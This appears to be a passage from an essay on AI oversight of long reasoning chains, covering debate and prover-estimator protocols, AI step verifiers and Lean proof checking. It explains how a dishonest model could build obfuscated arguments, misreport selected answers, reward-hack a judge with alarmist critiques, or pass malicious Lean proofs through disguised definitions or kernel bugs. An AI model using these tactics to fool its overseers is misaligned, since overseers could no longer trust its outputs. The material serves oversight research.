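A deduction is close to the worst case for the first method because one wrong step can change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered human mistakes, but not much against a model that can choose which answers to misreport. If five people judge each of 1,000 steps, a model needs to misreport only three of the 5,000 answers to get one bad step accepted. Finding those three by random checks would take well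 over 1,000 questions, so the overseer might as well read the whole chain.

### When nobody can find the false claim

The prime-counting debate worked because Bob always knew which half contained the lie. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

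Suppose a false conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which, so each looks 99% likely to be true. The honest debater has to pick one to challenge and has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The other 99% of the time, the overseer checks a true subclaim, accepts it and declares the dishonest debater the winner. If the debate continues by dividing the chosen subclaim into 100 more, and the flaw is just as well hidden among those, the chance of finding it falls to one in 10,000.

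An honest debater may insist that a long argument contains a mistake without being able to identify it, but a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the critic says that any given step is almost certainly right but the argument as a whole is wrong. Requiring critics to identify the mistake lets dishonest debaters win with obfuscated arguments, while dropping that requirement lets them defeat long arguments that are correct. Checking a few steps hardly helps the overseer tell the two kinds of argument apart, because every step in the correct argument is right and 99 out of 100 are right in the obfuscated one.

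Such arguments are surprisingly easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The statements "A" and "if A, then F" together imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second is true because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. Someone who is unsure about A can't tell which one is false. Each statement can then be defended in the same way, using a new statement with a 50% chance of being true. After seven rounds there are 128 claims. Only one is false, and each has less than a 1% chance of being it.

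An overseer who read all 128 claims and demanded a proof of each would not get a valid proof of the false one. Obfuscation is mainly a problem for methods in which the overseer leaves most of the claims unread.

The standard example in mathematics is RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, though nobody knew its factors when Barnes and Christiano wrote. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one to attack could use that ability to find a factor. This argument looks suspicious, and an overseer could learn to distrust arguments that depend on hard factoring problems. Barnes and Christiano found no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

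The honest physics arguments were long and fragile too. Two had about 30 parts each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The overseer often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single part to favour the honest side, which was probably unrealistic.

An expert may feel that an argument approaches a problem in an unnatural way, but that feeling can come from having solved many similar problems and may be hard to turn into an argument that a non-expert can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust large arguments when random checking would work, either because the argument is small enough to search or because its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong. Otherwise, we need a way to recognise arguments in which a debater could have found any mistake.

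### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) offers a partial solution. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

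Before the first round, Alice says whether the main claim is true and Bob gives its probability. A random draw using Bob's probability comes out true or false, and Alice gets a small reward if it agrees with her. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. She divides the current claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
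3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A computer uses Bob's probabilities to draw a true or false answer for each subclaim, and works out whether the current claim would hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

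In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The possible rewards grow each round, so this judgement counts the most.

This example uses the same false conclusion with 100 subclaims but ignores the changing size of the rewards. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Every draw from this distribution includes one false subclaim, which makes the conclusion false. Alice gains nothing because this matches Bob's first answer.

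She now has to pick a subclaim and say which way Bob is wrong about it. If she picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She could gain 0.99 by saying that Bob's probability for the false subclaim is too high, but she doesn't know which subclaim is false, so on average she gains nothing. Her inability to find the flaw, which helped her in ordinary debate, now prevents her from winning.

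### Why the argument has to be stable

Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, so the conclusion is true, and Bob gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim. Alice can pick any subclaim, argue that 99% is too low, and gain 0.01. That is better than the average of zero she got for lying, but a dishonest Alice also gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, so it could take hundreds of debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

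The protocol therefore works best for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the main claim's answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the mistakes are related.

Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. Ten of those 40 would have to be mistaken to remove the majority. If ten chosen at random are mistaken, each of the 40 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. For the conclusion that needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, because if one subclaim chosen at random is false, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail.

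With d levels of subdivision, an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average if it can answer every question correctly. A capable enough estimator can limit a prover that is right about only 60% of questions to roughly 60% of that amount. This limit on dishonest provers holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability makes the protocol reject true claims rather than accept false ones.

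The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ. Suppose three rounds of ten-way division cover 1,000 steps, so d is 3. If ρ is 4 at every level, ρᵈ is 64. In a deduction where every step has to hold, ρ is 10 and ρᵈ is 1,000, which is no improvement on reading every step. Prover-estimator debate therefore helps little with the long chains of deductions that stepwise checking suits best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could require machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use their protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

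### What remains unsolved

The protocol rejects a claim if the prover can find only an unstable argument for it, even when both systems correctly judge the claim to be true. It must, because it can't distinguish unstable but correct arguments from obfuscated ones. The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many questions, so it gives systems an incentive to answer correctly, but an overseer can't use it to confirm that a particular answer is right.

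Proving that a good estimator exists also doesn't show how to train one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is impractical because getting those answers would take exponential computing power. Ordinary training would have to find a similar estimator some other way. Bob's probabilities must also cover every combination of true and false subclaims, and the upper limit on his effort grows like 2³ᑫ for q subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so in practice the 100-way example would need several smaller divisions.

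The earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. The three researchers who found and fixed the mistake joined the original three authors. Even with the correction, the protocol doesn't protect against systematic human errors or against a prover that hides information in its choice of subclaims.

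### Experiments with people and language models

The most relevant tests for a human overseer used reading comprehension questions. The debaters could read a long article, and tried to convince a judge by quoting short passages from it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In early experiments, debate between humans did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, while a 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Results have been more encouraging with newer models as both debaters and judges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate was better than hearing from a single AI adviser, but only when the judge was capable enough.

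Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a way to train models. One Gemini model both solved competition-style mathematics problems and criticised the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each final answer was right, without access to the correct answers. When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it:

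| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the AI judge alone and training with the correct answers. Peak accuracy rose by only two percentage points, but the stability may matter more, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

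The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe criticisms that still used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Such criticisms show the danger of an opponent that exploits false alarms. The word limit helped, but it may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

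The judge read every solution in full, so this experiment doesn't show that an overseer could safely read one step and skip the rest. The solutions were also quick to read, and obfuscation is most worrying in arguments that are too long to read quickly.

Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on reading comprehension questions and used larger language models to judge the final subclaims. During training, the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from a medium-sized model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them probabilities close to 50%.

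Guan and Hou attribute the failure mainly to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from them, and don't think the failure refutes the theory. The models may also have been too weak to divide a claim sensibly or recognise which subclaims were true. Training the largest one for just 120 rounds took four days. The debates were shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether an estimator can defeat obfuscated arguments.

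## How far can AI systems help a person check a step?

An overseer who reads every step can still use an AI assistant. The assistant can point to a suspect step, split a step into smaller ones, or show only the premises that a step needs. In the faulty solution to the fraction problem, it might point out that the problem gives 2/5 where the model wrote 3/5. It might also split the cross-multiplication into separate lines, or show x = 5 next to the only equation it relies on, 5x = 9x − 20.

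### Showing only the premises a step needs

By step 50 of a chain, most of the accepted claims are irrelevant to the next inference. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding the irrelevant claims makes a step easier to check. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, number the facts in a problem and cite by number whatever each step used. The same model then checked each step, seeing only the claims it cited, and a chain passed if all its steps passed.

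The test used 600 chains from arithmetic problems, date puzzles and letter puzzles. Half were valid and half contained mistakes.

| What GPT-3.5 saw | Valid chains accepted | Faulty chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% |
| One step, with all earlier claims | 66% | 48% |
| One step, with the cited claims only | 85% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every chain of reasoning when it judged the whole chain at once. Judging one step at a time caught far more mistakes but raised many false alarms. Hiding claims irrelevant to each step cut the false alarm rate from 34% to 15%, though GPT-3.5 still accepted 46% of the faulty chains. The method was no better than judging the whole chain on letter puzzles, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

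One of the rejected steps calculated April's rainfall, which was 0.35 inches less than March's 0.81 inches. The model correctly worked out 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the 0.35-inch difference, so a checker couldn't tell where 0.81 came from. As with the badly cited steps in P-FOLIO, the model only has to add the missing citation.

Misreadings are harder to catch. In another problem, Melanie starts with 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has after her parents give her some more. GPT-3.5 counted the quarters as 250 extra pennies, treating "pennies" as an amount of money instead of a kind of coin. The calculation follows from the cited fact if "pennies" is read that way, so the method missed the mistake.

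Since hiding premises can't make an invalid deduction valid, an overseer can let an untrusted model choose which ones to display, as long as ordinary software copies them word for word from the list. (ARES also limited the premises, but to claims that had themselves scored well.)

### Expanding a step until it closes or fails

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has an AI agent try to write out the missing reasoning in each step of a proof. If a careful attempt to fill in a step fails, the step may contain a gap. The agent has to reach the same conclusion by the same route, and it sorts everything it uses into three groups:

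- claims from the proof's own context, such as earlier results and assumptions that are still in force
- outside results, such as published theorems
- trivial background, such as the rules of algebra

Sun illustrates this with the usual proof that √2 is irrational, which at one point says that a is even because a² is even. The proof's context supplies the facts that a² is even and that a is a whole number. The step's warrant is an outside result, that any whole number with an even square is itself even. Writing the warrant down lets the overseer ask whether it is true.

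Every step starts open. It becomes verified only when its expanded version is complete and each outside result has a proof or a precise source. The agent may call a step flawed only if it can show a specific fault, such as a false statement or a theorem used where its conditions don't hold. It then rechecks the alleged fault and reopens the step if the objection was only about wording or a standard convention. The agent can also split a step that is too large.

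The agent accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects a proof if a fault remains after the second examination, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress. The distinction between open and flawed steps is useful to an overseer because an open step needs more detail from the model, while a flawed one must be removed.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a set of research problems that mathematicians published as a challenge for AI. Experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. All the methods below used GPT-5.4, and the numbers are averages over three runs. A method got credit for rejecting a proof only if it also located a fault.

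| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, simple prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Judging each proof as a whole caught about eight of the ten invalid ones. Sun's method rejected all ten but failed to verify three valid ones. Plain sentence-by-sentence checking got the same total, so the test gives better evidence for checking a proof in small pieces than for sorting each step's support into groups. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 proofs right when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, but he suspects that the published solutions were in its training data.

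All three simpler methods accepted one particular invalid proof. It relies on the rule that a space covering another k times over has k times the other's Euler characteristic (a number that describes a space's shape). The rule holds for spaces built from finitely many pieces, but the proof applied it to an infinite one. In ten further runs on a shortened version of this proof, Sun's method did not accept it nine times. But it called the step flawed because the claim contradicted something already established, which is not a fault in a proof by contradiction.

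### Why unstated conventions look like gaps

The three valid proofs that Sun's method failed to verify all depend on things specialists take for granted. One concerns a group inside a semisimple Lie group, a kind of continuous group of symmetries. Specialists in that area assume that such Lie groups are linear, meaning matrices can represent them. The proof needs this assumption, which isn't part of the general definition. When Sun gave the agent the assumption and a sketch of the official solution, it verified the proof.

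The other two proofs invert the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, and zero has no inverse. Experts accepted the proofs because the matrices used in practice for this type of problem have only positive diagonal entries.

Counting these three as errors is a little harsh, because by the strict test of whether a step follows from what is written, the agent was right to hold back. A person with the relevant knowledge could resolve each case by adding one sentence to the premises, and an assistant that names the missing assumption has given them most of what they need to write it. But a person without that knowledge can't tell whether a proposed "convention" is standard or just makes the model's step work.

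### Making hidden premises visible

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) set a stricter rule for such cases. Their system can add a convention to an argument only if practitioners would assume it by default, a published source states it, and it fully answers the objection. It then records the convention as an assumption that anyone can challenge.

Theoria rewrites an answer as a series of lists, each showing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one list to the next needs a stated reason, which must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate AI judges check each kind of reason. In the fraction problem, the condition that 3x − 7 is not zero would need its own entry and its own reason, because cross-multiplying wouldn't be enough to justify adding it.

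Saldivar and Slivinski divide the chance of missing an error into two parts:

P(miss) = P(not visible) + P(visible) × P(judge misses it when visible)

Suppose that ordinary prose completely hides 30% of unstated premises, and that a judge misses 10% of the rest. The judge then misses 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. If the format makes every premise visible, this falls to 10% even though the judge is no better. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore predicted that their format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, but not with arithmetic errors, which are just as visible in prose.

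They tested the prediction on 95 arguments from 15 subjects, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 did the judging both times.

| Planted error | Caught when judging the whole argument | Caught when judging each change |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 20 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
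| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

This is good evidence that layout matters, and the layout helps where an overseer most needs help. In Ought's film-review experiment, people mostly failed to notice missing support. Listing every change could help people too, but this test used only AI judges.

Theoria had no such advantage on real answers. It certified 105 of 185 answers to expert-level questions, and 96 of those 105 matched the answer key. Two AI judges rated whole answers instead. Of the 105 answers each judge was most confident in, 97 matched for one judge and 98 for the other. Theoria also declined to certify 58 correct answers. But the three methods tended to fail on different questions. Of the 109 answers that at least two methods certified, 102 were correct, a slightly higher share than for any one method.

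### How accurate are AI verifiers?

The best published verifiers catch most wrong steps in olympiad mathematics, but they miss enough to matter in a long chain. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had people with mathematical training spend more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They counted a step as correct only if it was properly justified and didn't depend on an earlier mistake.

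Of the 29 verifiers in the test, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates of accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 83.4%. Its published scores imply that it missed about 21% of wrong steps and rejected about 12% of correct ones. The older GPT-4.1 missed about 86% of wrong steps because it approved nearly every step.

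Finding the first error was harder. GPT-5 scored 70.6% when asked directly where the first error was, but 76.7% when it had to judge every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. The same change raised Gemini's score from 52.5% to 66.1%. More thinking time also helped, but taking a majority vote over several quick verdicts from a small model didn't.

In April 2026, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on AI-written olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench (*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*). Average balanced accuracy on whole proofs ranged from 76.6% for the smallest Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini. The smaller models were also more likely to change their verdict when asked again.

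Naik and colleagues found that verifiers commonly miss errors in two ways. They copy the flawed reasoning into their own analysis and approve it, or they invent the missing justification and give the proof credit for it. Sun's agent is instructed not to replace the original inference with a different argument, which guards against the second mistake. Naik and colleagues' remedy was to prompt the verifier to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

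A strict instruction to check step by step made verifiers less accurate in this study, mainly because they rejected more correct proofs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most. The researchers suspect that the models overlooked parts of the proof that resolved an apparent problem in a step, such as a case that the proof covers later. An overseer can limit these mistaken rejections by asking the model that writes the proof to put each claim after the claims that support it.

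Assigning partial credit looks harder still. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts then graded each solution from 0 to 7. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and larger disagreements lower the score more.

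No model reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, even with the official solution and marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached only 0.53, and an overseer checking a new result has neither. But a model also scores lower if it finds the mistake but takes off the wrong number of points, so these scores probably understate how many errors the models found.

### Where to spend an expert's time

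If AI systems can write proofs faster than experts can read them, somebody has to decide which proofs the experts see. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI verifier reject as many invalid proofs as it can while keeping its false alarm rate below a fixed limit, so that few good ideas are lost. Experts would then read the rest.

Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, r the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, and f its false alarm rate. For each valid proof that gets through, the number of proofs an expert reads is, on average:

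1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

Suppose 5% of proofs are valid and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, repeated voting by gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of invalid proofs, so experts would have to read about 13 proofs for each valid one. The researchers' method rejected 70.4%, which would reduce the number to about seven. With additional training, it rejected 89.6%, which would reduce the number to about three.

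One method separates looking for errors from confirming them. A proposer examines the whole solution, then its parts, then parts of those parts, and lists anything that might be wrong. A validator takes one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. In a comparison, the same model judged specific alleged errors much more reliably than whole proofs.

Unlike Ling and colleagues' checker, the proposer and validator see the complete problem and solution at every stage. Nie and colleagues worry that a part judged in isolation may seem wrong only for lack of context. The restricted view suits an overseer deciding whether to accept a step, who needs to see exactly what supports it, and the full view suits an assistant looking for faults.

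Across three collections of problems, the method cut the number of invalid proofs reaching experts by an average of 46%, or 57% with training. The researchers set the rejection thresholds using the test proofs themselves, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic. At the 5% limit on false alarms, the untrained version still let through 42% of invalid proofs on the research-level problems. That is acceptable when an expert reads every proof that passes, but it would be reckless for the overseer to accept those proofs without further checking.

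### Flagged mistakes in published papers

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, in some cases by giving counterexamples to theorems as stated. He checked each flag himself and confirmed all five.

One was in a 2023 paper he co-wrote. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed the kernels of certain maps (roughly, which inputs they send to the same place), though the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

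He most likes how quickly he can check a flag. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows him why, he can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Five flags are also too few to estimate precisely how often such flags are real. If only 60% were, all five would still be real about 8% of the time.

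In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs. The judge raised the three false alarms because it compared the proofs with a longer human one, which also covered a case that the problem hadn't asked about. Nie and colleagues ran their method on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed major results, and found mistakes in all of them that human experts then confirmed. The main conclusions still held after corrections.

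### Do people check better with an AI critic?

None of these studies compared people who had an AI critic with people who checked the same work alone, so the results don't measure how much a critic helps. The older studies of reading-comprehension debates did test whether debate made human judges more accurate, but judging a quoted passage differs from checking a deduction.

A critic could make an overseer worse at checking the steps it doesn't flag. Suppose an overseer working alone misses 20% of wrong steps. A critic then flags 70% of all wrong steps, and the overseer confirms every one. If the overseer still catches 80% of the remaining errors, only 6% of wrong steps get through. But if the absence of a flag reassures the overseer so much that they miss two-thirds of the remaining errors, 20% get through, as they did without the critic, and the only benefit is the time saved. An experiment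 should therefore count misses among unflagged steps separately. Until someone has run one that does, the overseer would do well to read each step before seeing the critic's assessment.

### When the verifier shares the proposer's blind spots

The main objection to relying on AI help is that a verifier may have learned the same false claims as the model it is checking, especially if both learned from the same data. Saldivar and Slivinski accept that their judges may share mistaken beliefs about a theorem. A reader of Castillo-Ramirez's post raised the related worry that AI systems learn from a mathematical literature that contains errors. Both worries fit the earlier finding that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

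Some direct evidence supports the objection. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) summarises results from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs graded by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.4% of proofs correctly, compared with 90.4% for people, but models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude. However, GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to see.

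Verifiers miss some errors because of what they have just read. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a team of AI agents working on open problems. A critic that had seen earlier drafts of one proof accepted incomplete versions of it seven times, while a critic that started afresh rejected all of them. Giving the verifier only the finished step and its premises takes almost no extra work and should avoid this problem.

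Starting fresh doesn't supply missing knowledge. On another problem in *ProofCouncil*, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references didn't establish. When the researchers gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious only after being given a human solution. Without that solution, an overseer who asked the model whether the gap mattered would have been falsely reassured.

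Searching for mistakes in a different way can help even when the models are similar. Nie and colleagues' method found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review with recent Claude and GPT models had missed it. One success doesn't show how often the method would find mistakes that others miss, but it is a reason to prefer a new kind of check to another similar review.

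An overseer can also test what a verifier misses by planting known errors in a chain and counting how many it catches. The errors have to be realistic. Ospanov and colleagues found that models agreed better with the reference grades when another model had planted the errors than when people had, so a test built from model-planted errors will probably overstate a verifier's ability.

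## What is left for people when software checks every inference?

A human overseer sometimes accepts a wrong step, and every extra step is another chance to do so. Proof-checking software applies the same fixed rules to the ten-millionth step as to the first. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, it accepts no wrong step, however long the chain is. People still have to check whether the theorem is the one they meant to prove, which assumptions it depends on, and whether the program works.

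Hales notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that checking a proof down to the basic rules of logic takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. Mathematicians' favourite program for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

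### What the kernel does with three lines

The part of Lean that decides whether a proof is correct is a fairly small program called the kernel. This proof shows that if p is true, p implies q, and q implies r, then r is true:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) (hqr : q → r) : r :=
  have hq : q := hpq hp
  hqr hq
```

The first line states the theorem. It names the three assumptions (hp is a proof of p, and so on) and ends with r, the claim to prove. The kernel first confirms that the line makes sense, for example that p and q are both statements, so that one can imply the other.

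In Lean, a proof that p implies q works as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The second line applies hpq to hp. The kernel confirms that hp is a proof of p, which hpq requires, so the result is a proof of q, as the line states. The third line applies hqr to that result in the same way and gets a proof of r. This is the conclusion stated in the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

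If the last line were "hqr hp", the kernel would reject it, because hqr takes a proof of q and hp is a proof of p. Both working lines use the same rule as Hilbert's definition of a proof.

People rarely write proofs in such detail. For the last step of the fraction problem, they could write:

```
theorem last_step (x : ℤ) (h : 5 * x = 6 * x - 14) : x = 14 := by omega
```

Here omega is a program that searches for proofs about whole numbers, and the kernel checks whatever omega finds. A bug in omega might stop it from finding a proof, but can't make a working kernel accept an invalid one. The same is true of an AI model that writes the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

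### A correct proof that 5/8 equals 2/5

The faulty solution to the fraction problem ended with x = 5, which makes the fraction 5/8 instead of 2/5. Lean nevertheless accepts this theorem:

```
theorem five_works : 5 / (3 * 5 - 7) = 2 / 5 := rfl
```

The proof rfl works when both sides of an equation come to the same value, and here they do. Unless the writer specifies otherwise, Lean treats the numbers in 5/8 and 2/5 as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and discards the remainder when dividing them. Both sides are then 0, so the theorem amounts to 0 = 0. The proof is correct, but the writer meant fractions. If the writer had specified rational numbers, the proof would have failed.

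Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the opposite kind in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but nobody can prove it.

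A successful proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, but it can't reveal mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, similarly warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one intended.

Reading the statement is usually easy for an expert, but it can be a large job when Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed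 to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list.

He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. It rules out definitions that wrongly leave a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still work.

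### Hidden assumptions and disguised statements

Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. A writer can add more, including an axiom that asserts the theorem itself, or can leave a placeholder called "sorry" where a proof should be. Both are easy to catch, because a one-line command lists everything a theorem assumes.

Disguised definitions are harder to catch. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a writer called Sonny presents seven tiny files that all compile. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one seems to prove that 1 is prime, and one is a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4. The list of axioms exposes two of the six fakes, and a third gets through an ordinary build by skipping the kernel. The other three pass every automatic check, including a check by a separate kernel. Only someone who reads the definitions will notice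 that the familiar symbols don't have their usual meaning.

The Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It tells users to treat any unreviewed AI-written proof as malicious. For such proofs it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone puts the trusted statement in a short separate file, and comparator checks whether the long proof establishes exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms. People then need to read only the short file and the definitions it uses.

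### When the kernel was wrong

The Collatz conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI help, that Lean accepted even though it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

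A bug like this is serious because anything follows from a contradiction, so someone who knew about the bug could have used it to "prove" any theorem. A kernel's errors also differ from those of a tired overseer, whose scattered mistakes add up over a long chain. A faulty kernel can be right about millions of ordinary steps and wrong every time a proof uses one particular feature.

The usual protection is to recheck a proof with a kernel that different people wrote. This failed for the Collatz disproof, because a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. De Moura still thinks the approach works, since defeating it took two separate bugs, but says users need up-to-date versions of both programs.

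Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed by independent checkers. He doesn't know of any case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He also argues that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel, which leaves more room for bugs. His point about the track record is fair, but separate checkers can also test an exported copy of the proof without running any of the code that produced it. That matters when an untrusted AI wrote the code.

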